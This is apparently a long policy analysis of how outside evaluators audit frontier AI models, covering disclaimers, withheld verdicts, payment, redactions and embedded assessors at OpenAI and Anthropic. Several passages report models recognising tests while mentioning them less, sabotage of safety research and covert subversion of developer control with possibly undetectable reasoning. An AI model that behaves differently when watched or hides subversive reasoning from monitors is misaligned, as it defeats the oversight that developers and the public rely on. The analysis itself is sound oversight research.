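The White House accord may have strengthened the evaluators' bargaining position, because six companies now need auditors by the end of the year and few organizations have experience assessing frontier models. If several respected evaluators publicly turned a company down, it would be expected to explain why. But the companies choose their auditors, and one that is short of time might settle for an auditor that asks for less.

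Besides METR, Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with more, including Hugging Face. There is no sign that any of them is more lenient than METR, and SecureBio's knowledge of biological risks could not replace METR's experience with loss of control. But a developer with several evaluators could lose one and still truthfully say that outsiders assess its models.

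Refusing to take part can be a mistake even when taking part does more harm than no outside test, because the developer may hire a more lenient evaluator instead. Suppose that excess trust raises harm by 25%, above the 18% limit for an evaluator with d at 0.3 and r at 0.5. If the evaluator takes part, expected harm is 106% of what it would be with no outside test. If it refuses, the developer may release the model untested, which gives 100%, or hire an evaluator with a d of 0.1, which gives 119% if the public trusts the replacement just as much. On these invented numbers, refusing is better only if the chance of such a replacement is below one in three.

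A less familiar replacement might reassure people less. If it brings only half as much excess trust, expected harm is 107%, and refusing is better unless the chance of a replacement is above about 91%. So a famous evaluator has more reason than an obscure one to refuse a bad contract, because a developer can replace the evaluator's tests more easily than its reputation.

If every good evaluator turned down the same contract, the developer would have a harder time finding a replacement, but it might then claim the EU Code of Practice's exception for companies that cannot find a suitable evaluator. Regulators would have to decide whether an evaluator that rejected the terms counts as unavailable.

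Evaluators that refuse a contract can still test the model after its release, as METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen suggests, and they can publish their findings without the developer's approval. For a hazard that any customer could trigger, this may be nearly as good as a short test before release, though customers are exposed to the hazard in the meantime. Testing after release is a poor substitute when the hazard is inside the company. METR could not have learned from public models what OpenAI's agents had written on their message board, or how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving.

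## How have outside organizations guarded against lending their names?

An evaluator that accepts a developer's terms can still limit how much credit the developer gets from its work. It can attach a disclaimer to its results, decline to give a verdict, refuse payment, publish the terms it worked under, or criticize the developer's reasoning in public. Evaluators have tried all of these measures, mostly without being legally required to, and some measures have worked better than others.

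### Disclaimers

The UK's AI Security Institute has the broadest disclaimer, stating that it does not designate any system as safe. This takes no effort and covers every test the institute runs, but it helps only people who know about it. A purchasing manager who reads in a launch post that a British government body tested a model is unlikely to look for the disclaimer.

A disclaimer works better next to the result. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic printed the institute's own account of a three-day test of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The institute found no sabotage but explained why this was limited evidence. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

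A further problem was that Opus 4.6 recognized tests better than Opus 4.5 but mentioned them less often. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 answered correctly 80% of the time, against 72% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic wrote below this account that the findings "largely corroborate our internal analysis". That was fair, since its own analysis had found the same pattern of evaluation awareness. But that sentence is the easiest to quote, and someone who reads only that sentence misses every caveat. An evaluator usually can't control what a developer repeats elsewhere. The Opus 5.5 launch post, for example, left out METR's caveats.

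Saying what a test was for may help more than warning about what it doesn't prove. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators specify why they developed an evaluation, which risks it tests for and the contexts to which its results apply. A hospital that read "We tested whether the model sabotages AI safety research" would know at once that the test had nothing to do with patient records, which it couldn't learn from "This is not a safety certificate."

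### Declining to give a verdict

Apollo Research was more cautious about the same model. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, less than two weeks before the release. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo decided it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo concluded that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

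In the simple model, Apollo was in effect reporting that d, the chance of finding a hazard, was close to zero, so a reader who began with a 10% estimate of the risk should have stayed at 10%. If Apollo had published "no egregious misalignment" as a result, even with a caveat, some readers would probably have lowered their estimate.

The institute and Apollo faced a similar problem and made different choices, both of which seem defensible. The model mentioned testing often in Apollo's scenarios but rarely in the institute's, so Apollo had more reason to distrust its results. The institute also had findings that evaluation awareness did not undermine, including its measurement of that awareness.

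Apollo's decision had no visible effect on the release. Anthropic did not wait for the experiments that Apollo thought necessary. In the abstract of the system card, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 well-aligned and did not mention Apollo, whose summary appears on page 119. In the introduction, it thanked its outside testers "for their assessment" of the model, although Apollo had declined to make a formal one.

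*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong post, complains that Anthropic buried the episode as a procedural footnote when it should have been "a flashing alarm". "Footnote" is a little unfair, since the summary has its own numbered section. Anthropic also investigated the problem, and believed that if Opus 4.6 were far less aware of being tested, it would behave only slightly worse than its results showed. But the public still had to rely on the developer's judgement about the question that the outside evaluator had been unable to answer.

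### Refusing payment

METR refuses payment, and Transluce, which has a published independence policy, did the same for a six-week pilot at OpenAI, as it explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both still receive some free resources. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and workspace, and METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Such help is easier to justify than a fee because an evaluator can't pay salaries with it, but it still benefits the evaluator somewhat beyond the test.

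An organization that refuses payment from a developer can still have other reasons to please it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not one. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic under the legal standards for accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

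The comparison with accountants is useful but somewhat harsh. A company can find an accountant who has no friends on its staff, but so few people can evaluate a frontier model that a rule excluding everyone with social ties might leave nobody competent. METR's disclosure at least lets readers allow for those ties. Gyges's point about revocable authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator cannot make its authority irrevocable by changing its own rules.

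Several proposals would change who pays auditors and who chooses them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would have frontier developers pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum.

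The fund resembles the central pool from which the researchers in Gujarat paid pollution auditors, but those researchers also assigned the auditors at random. If developers paid jointly but each still picked its own evaluator, an evaluator would worry less about losing one client's fees but just as much about losing its invitation. The Forum is also the developers' own industry body, so the arrangement would look independent only if someone else distributed the money.

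### Publishing the conditions

An evaluator that can't get good terms can still publish the terms it worked under. The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes common rules for outside evaluations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions. Transluce plans to use it to document its staff's working conditions in its report on the OpenAI pilot. A common format should make omissions easier to see, since a reader who has seen ten reports that state the testing time will notice when an eleventh doesn't. That makes readers more like Milgrom's sceptical buyer.

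METR adopted AEF-1 early, with its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The companies still controlled non-public information, though METR disclosed that limit.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that sets five conditions for the work of outside evaluators placed inside AI developers to be credible. It was published on 18 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for such placements. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, and a member of METR's policy staff.

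| What the signatories ask for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with developers and no pay that depends on findings | A flat fee is allowed, so an evaluator may still hope for the next contract |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who may say publicly where they disagree | The developer still chooses them |
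| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, and direct contact with the company's board | The developer may redact intellectual property, which covers much of the best evidence |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | The developer may simply not invite the evaluator back |
| The same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | The evaluator may have too few people to use it |

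The effect of the redaction rule depends heavily on its wording. The signatories would let developers remove only what protects "critical interests" such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and would limit how long the redaction process takes. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. It could plausibly have defended many of those cuts under the letter's rule. The dispute would then have been about whether each interest was critical, which nobody outside the two organizations could have judged.

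The letter is also addressed to developers, and its signatories did not promise to turn down work that fell short of its conditions. They signed in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their organizations. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced its pilot at OpenAI. Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and published these limits itself, as one would want from an evaluator that accepts them. But if evaluators are willing to work without certain conditions, those conditions are a bargaining position rather than a minimum.

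### Publishing disagreements

In October 2025, Anthropic let METR publicly criticize one of its risk reports for the first time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks.

METR grades each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the developer's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to some claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical issue would probably affect it. The grades make it harder for developers to dismiss serious objections or for critics to exaggerate minor ones.

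These exchanges improved Anthropic's reports. A draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant, in large part because Anthropic had revised its report. METR also asked Anthropic to summarize some redacted information about how its models differed. Anthropic kept the details secret but added a statement to the public report that it had shared them with METR.

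In March 2026, Anthropic's revisions to the report on Opus 4.6 similarly led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR remained unsure about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

METR withdrew some objections for reasons that readers can't check. For example, it wanted to know why Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with safety research, and it withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private. METR marks such cases, so readers at least learn that it had an objection, but they have to take its word that the answer was good.

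METR did not use the "critical" grade in its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 or May 2026. That may be because the models were safe enough, but timing also mattered. METR wrote in May that without external evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers were inadequate. That evidence included the model's record over months of public use, which Anthropic could not have had when it released the model in February. METR's agreement therefore supports the conclusion that the risk was low, but it supports the original decision to release much less.

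The most pointed disagreement so far is about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup as considerable but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

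Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR could object publicly only because it had read both versions and had the right to publish. With access alone, it could have complained to Anthropic in private, but the public would have kept the more reassuring impression.

METR also tells readers what it had to leave out. Its risk assessments now begin with a statement about redactions, and its November assessment added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are limited, because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the secrets Anthropic had asked it to protect. The terms have improved in one respect. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in March, May and October 2026, and METR had said it wanted future terms to cover only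 redactions. Its description of the November terms mentions redaction rights but no veto.

METR cannot insist on any of these reviews. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, may request an external review but had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR still reviewed two sections of that report, so Anthropic evidently chose to arrange the review. The company can also change the rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new arrangements for redaction and review among the changes to its policy since the previous report. The trust is probably a better judge than the company's managers of when a review is needed, but a regulator or a worried customer cannot trigger one.

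### Grading the assurance

A one-sentence mention of outside testing could mislead fewer people if it included a grade that everyone understood. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what an evaluator can see.

AAL-1 matches best practice as of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. A reader can conclude that a competent outsider examined the company's claims about that system, but has to assume that the company told the auditor the truth. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

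For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. At this level, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks from the company as a whole. A reader could then draw some conclusions about matters such as internal use of models, which a test of one product leaves out.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At these levels, auditors would take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and would examine its full range of relevant systems and processes. Only an AAL-4 audit would let a reader conclude that the company had not deceived the auditor about anything important, so no outside audit can offer that assurance today.

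The AI Security Institute has sorted its own tests in a similar way, describing three tiers in 2024. Light, automated tests take a few days and give low confidence that they have measured the most a model can do. Standard tests include some manual work and take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests can take several weeks. A worrying result in a quick test leads to a slower one. If the institute named the tier beside each published result, readers could tell a quick test from a thorough one without knowing the methods.

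Grades can also be misunderstood. A buyer who reads "independently audited at Level 1" may not know that there are four levels or that the first is the lowest. Because a level describes only how thorough the audit was, a company could advertise a high level even after a critical report. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, developers view risks differently and lack standard measures for them, which makes audit results hard to compare.

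Brundage and colleagues propose partial remedies. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and findings to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an audit of a model without internet access would lapse when the developer connected it to the internet. RINA's certificate for the factory in Karachi had no such provision, which would matter if conditions there really did change within weeks. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would audit the auditors under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. Without one, a lenient auditor could award itself a high level.

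### Testing without permission

Evaluators can test a model that is already on sale without an invitation. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen this way, and the AI Security Institute also tests models after release, both to monitor them and to have a baseline for judging new ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results for public models from several years. It found that the length of task models can complete on METR's largely software-based tests was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

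Evaluation that starts after a release lends the release very little legitimacy. The developer cannot announce a partnership at launch, because the evaluator has not yet started. Evaluators can also compare companies freely, whereas METR tried to avoid such comparisons in its May report on companies' internal models. A developer can still quote a favourable score later, but a rival with a better score can do the same.

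However, this independence is rarely complete. METR uses tokens from developers in its evaluations, and developers often hide the chain of thought from ordinary users. A developer could also close the account of a tester who tries to defeat its safeguards, since good-faith testing can look like misuse. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, which would protect researchers who follow established practices from punishment for such testing.

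### Better tests or better-informed readers?

Disclaimers, withheld verdicts and assurance levels correct how people interpret a test, but they don't help it find more hazards. In the break-even rule, they lower u, the extra harm from misplaced trust. Testing after release and giving evaluators the same access as senior staff can raise d. METR's published reviews do both, because Anthropic corrected its reports and readers learned what remained in dispute. Refusing payment mostly makes an evaluator more likely to report what it finds.

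An evaluator may need both kinds of safeguard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the weak test from before has a 30% chance of finding a hazard, the developer has a 14% chance of fixing what it finds, and excess trust raises harm by 10%. Expected harm is then about 105% of what it would be without the test. A disclaimer that halves the excess trust would lower this to 100.6%, while a promise from the developer that doubles the chance of a fix would lower it to 100.8%. Either alone still leaves people slightly worse off than no test would, but together they reduce harm to about 96%.

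Even a perfect disclaimer would reduce harm only to 95.8%, because the test prevents so little. An evaluator with limited bargaining power might therefore do better to write its own disclaimers, which usually need no concession from the developer, and use that power to get access and the developer's promises to fix the problems found.

The strongest safeguard would be to withdraw from an engagement, but no outside evaluator appears to have publicly done so with a frontier developer. Apollo came closest with Opus 4.6, when it did some of the work but withheld a verdict. Anthropic said it was still interested in testing with Apollo. More than a year after GPT-4's release, METR publicly corrected the belief that it had audited the model. The artists who leaked Sora did withdraw publicly, but they were not safety evaluators.

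This record is hard to interpret. Developers may have offered acceptable terms, or evaluators may have been afraid to lose access. Some evaluators may also have left quietly, because a confidentiality agreement can prevent them from revealing that they were ever involved. An evaluator could guard against that by asking, before it starts, for the right to announce that it has begun and that it has stopped. Anthropic granted METR the first of these rights when it let METR say publicly that a review was under way.

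## Does placing evaluators inside a company solve the problem?

Supporters of embedded assessment hope it will fix several weaknesses of outside testing. Evaluators who work inside a company can study a model during training, see how staff use it before release, and question the people who built it. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in autumn 2026 to host embedded evaluators, but OpenAI's terms fall well short of what its chief executive had promised in September.

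### The September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators and called on other companies to give such teams "employee-like access", so that they could check whether a company kept its safety commitments. Nolan (2026) reported the pledge the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei explained that the pledge was needed because, although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage that Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

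Sam Altman responded that day by calling employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", and NPR reported his statement as a vow that OpenAI would grant it. Employees of an AI company can ordinarily read internal messages, ask colleagues questions and stay for years, but they usually can't publish what they learn. An evaluator with the same rights would be well informed but would usually be unable to tell the public what they learned.

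Other companies favoured different arrangements. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks began before the September pledges and grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Elon Musk preferred that rival companies test each other's models.

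OpenAI began to set out its conditions ten days after Altman's promise, publishing four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Developers would have time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. Both conditions are common in outside testing, but they would let OpenAI keep some control over what the public learned.

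The White House accord followed a week later. A company can keep the accord's promise of an outside auditor or evaluator without giving anyone employee-like access. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI presented the pilots it announced in November as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz thought the pilots plausibly met the accord but clearly did not meet the pledge.

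### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced the pilots on 16 November. Three of the assessors, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are established evaluators. The fourth, Goodfire, specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
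| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with unedited chains of thought, selected internal tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December; no payment; one public report |
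| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internal activity | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.)

These assessments reach much further into the company than the usual pre-release test. METR, for example, can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI chose which training run to have assessed, but it picked its largest, which METR probably would have wanted to examine anyway. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

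Goodfire has a different role, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run is a poor choice to tell the public whether the run went well.

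Readers could easily miss this difference. *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus* (Dobler, 2026) translates as "OpenAI brings four independent examiners into its own house," and *Prüfer*, the word for examiner, is also part of the German word for a financial auditor. The article's summary raises the questions of who gets paid and what the assessors may publish, but someone who saw only the headline would have no reason to trust Goodfire's work less than METR's as a check on OpenAI.

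Transluce published its conditions in the most detail. It may use some of its own tests and request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant that access. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before they start. Transluce acknowledged that this arrangement falls short of employee-like access. It hopes to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

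Its most serious restriction is that Transluce may publish results only about released models, although it will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. Transluce has not said whether it could publish the result if OpenAI later released the model.

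Transluce can at least make sure that people above the project team hear about such a finding. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and it can go to the committee directly if that fails.

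How much this helps depends on the committee's independence. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site that campaigns for stricter oversight of the company, points out that nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The committee might be more independent than the full board, but a committee of the Foundation is still part of OpenAI, so an assessor that loses a dispute there has no outside body to appeal to.

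### When OpenAI refuses

An embedded assessor needs OpenAI's cooperation at several stages, and OpenAI can refuse at each one. Meta-transparency is the assessor's right to tell the public about these refusals and how they limited its conclusions. Apollo Research called OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of its pilot.

| What OpenAI refuses | What the assessor may publish | What readers still won't learn |
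|---|---|---|
| A request for more access | Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions | What the missing material would have shown |
| Publication of confidential information | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them; Transluce can disclose cuts that meaningfully affected its conclusions | The evidence that OpenAI removed |
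| Confirmation of something an employee said | Apollo can say that OpenAI declined, and how this limits its conclusions | Whether the employee was right |

OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind an unfavourable conclusion. Readers could then have to take that conclusion on trust.

Before Apollo can publish something an employee tells it, it needs either independent proof or formal confirmation from OpenAI, called attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend while staff were using an unreleased model. Apollo can look for proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records, or ask OpenAI to attest to the statement. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no proof, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and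 explain which conclusion is weaker as a result, but it presumably can't reveal what the engineer said.

Such a rule makes sense because the engineer might have been mistaken, and because a written confirmation puts the company on record, unlike a remark over lunch. The rule also gives OpenAI a chance to keep a damaging fact out of the report, but doing so would leave a trace. Apollo's readers will therefore know when OpenAI is withholding something, which is what Milgrom's sceptical buyer needed to know about a seller.

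What they should infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten of the statements Apollo wants to confirm would reveal a serious problem. If OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of those and 20% of the harmless ones, a refusal raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 31%. If it refuses 60% of the harmless ones, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance only to 13%. Meta-transparency is most useful when refusals are rare. An assessor could make it more useful by publishing how many requests OpenAI granted as well as how many it refused.

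### Talking to employees

Critics mainly objected to limits on the assessors' contact with OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to really be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

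Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Internal messages could serve the same purpose. An assessor can ask for a document only if it suspects the document exists, but staff might mention in a casual message a problem that nobody thought to include in a safety report. METR had the same difficulty with its Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI has reasons to protect its messages, which contain personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety. It could expose less of this material by letting assessors search only the channels where staff discuss training and monitoring.

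The rules on contact were especially sensitive because OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals came two days after the White House accord, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026). OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. The article accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly doing so. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but they quoted both OpenAI's explanation and the researchers'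 denial.

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work. Balesni, who had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said she had opened an executive's e-mail by accident, because the company had failed to remove an old access right, and had reported it within minutes.

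By 12 October OpenAI had published no further evidence for its accusation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes people for being candid with evaluators, but it could discourage candour even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong has reason to say as little as possible to an assessor, and the researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

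Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but it gave the assessors less access than Altman had promised. There is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The list of approved contacts partly does this, since people on it know that they may talk to Apollo, which should make them less nervous. The list is much less helpful to an employee who is not on it and has noticed a problem that managers would prefer to ignore, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but this helps only if the assessor already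 knows whom to ask for.

OpenAI's general answer to its critics was that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It is right about standards, but it didn't need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see, which was the measure Altman had chosen. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had also proposed conditions for embedding two months earlier. OpenAI could have adopted them or explained which it rejected.

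Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work, but he saw the pilots as a retreat from Altman's pledge and hoped they would lead to something closer to it. Apollo Research may hope so too. On 29 September, it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with much less. The pilot therefore falls short of Apollo's own standard, though six people working for four months can still learn far more than a team with three days and a finished model.

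### Access and evidence

Even if evaluators had complete access to a model, the public would not know from that alone whether it is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results are useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. A list of what an assessor could see shows readers where the assessor might have found a hazard. To learn whether there is one, they need to know what claim the assessor tested, whether the test could have shown the claim to be false, and what the result was.

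OpenAI's September principles go some way towards this. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines a safety claim there as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and asks developers to state the risks and conditions each claim covers, along with its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. An assessor inside the company is much better placed to answer the second question than one who sees only the finished model.

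Apollo will assess four such claims, and they are not equally easy to test.

Claim 1: Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.

Claim 2: Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.

Claim 3: Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

Claim 4: Any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. But finding no attempts supports it only if the fourth is true, because a model whose reasoning nobody could detect might have made attempts that left no sign. The second claim is limited by a familiar problem, since models may recognize the tests. The first avoids this problem because Apollo can examine what training rewarded instead of how the model behaves when questioned. That requires records of how and why OpenAI changed the training, which Apollo will get. This access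 may be the best argument for embedding evaluators, because more time with the finished model could not replace those records.

The fourth claim is likely to be the most contentious. Koch and his co-authors pointed out that OpenAI's own documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor than its predecessors. If Apollo concluded that subversive reasoning might go undetected, that would also weaken the third claim, and OpenAI could no longer cite the lack of recorded attempts as strong evidence of safety.

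Even a well-supported finding might change nothing. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were standards for measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities. OpenAI's pilots provide a version of that notification by sending Transluce's full findings to a board committee, but the committee is not an outsider. The published terms don't oblige OpenAI to fix what the assessors find.

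### Anthropic, Google and the others

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's study of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research came out three weeks later. The study is the most impressive product of close access so far, but it isn't entirely a result of the new arrangement, because it took 11 weeks and so must have started in August, before Amodei's essay.

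Anthropic's other large programme raises harder questions about independence. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team to test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, far more than the $71 million in METR's recent funding commitments.

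Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. This is honest, but a consulting company with a billion-dollar stake in a partnership has more to lose from a quarrel than a nonprofit that takes no fee. Anthropic's own criteria, set out in October, are that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on how much of its business comes from Anthropic. The share may be quite small for a company of Accenture's size, but the people in Faculty who do the evaluations might depend on Anthropic's business much more.

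Accenture could also fill a gap. It helps businesses and governments use AI, and Anthropic expects Accenture's tests to draw on that experience. A hospital worried about errors in patient records would probably learn more from an evaluator that has watched hospitals use AI than from METR, which concentrates on the risk of losing control of AI. But Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it also benefits when they find AI trustworthy.

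Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced an embedded programme of its own by early December, though Google took part in the discussions about a standards body and signed the White House accord. A standards body could eventually do more good than any single pilot if it settled what access evaluators should get, but the discussions don't give evaluators any access now.

Amodei first offered to embed evaluators voluntarily, and now he wants a law to require it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access as the third of the principles for AI legislation that he proposed in a second essay. Such a law would matter more than another pledge. OpenAI's November terms, compared with its September promise, show how far a company can narrow a voluntary commitment without formally withdrawing it.

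### Better informed and more dependent

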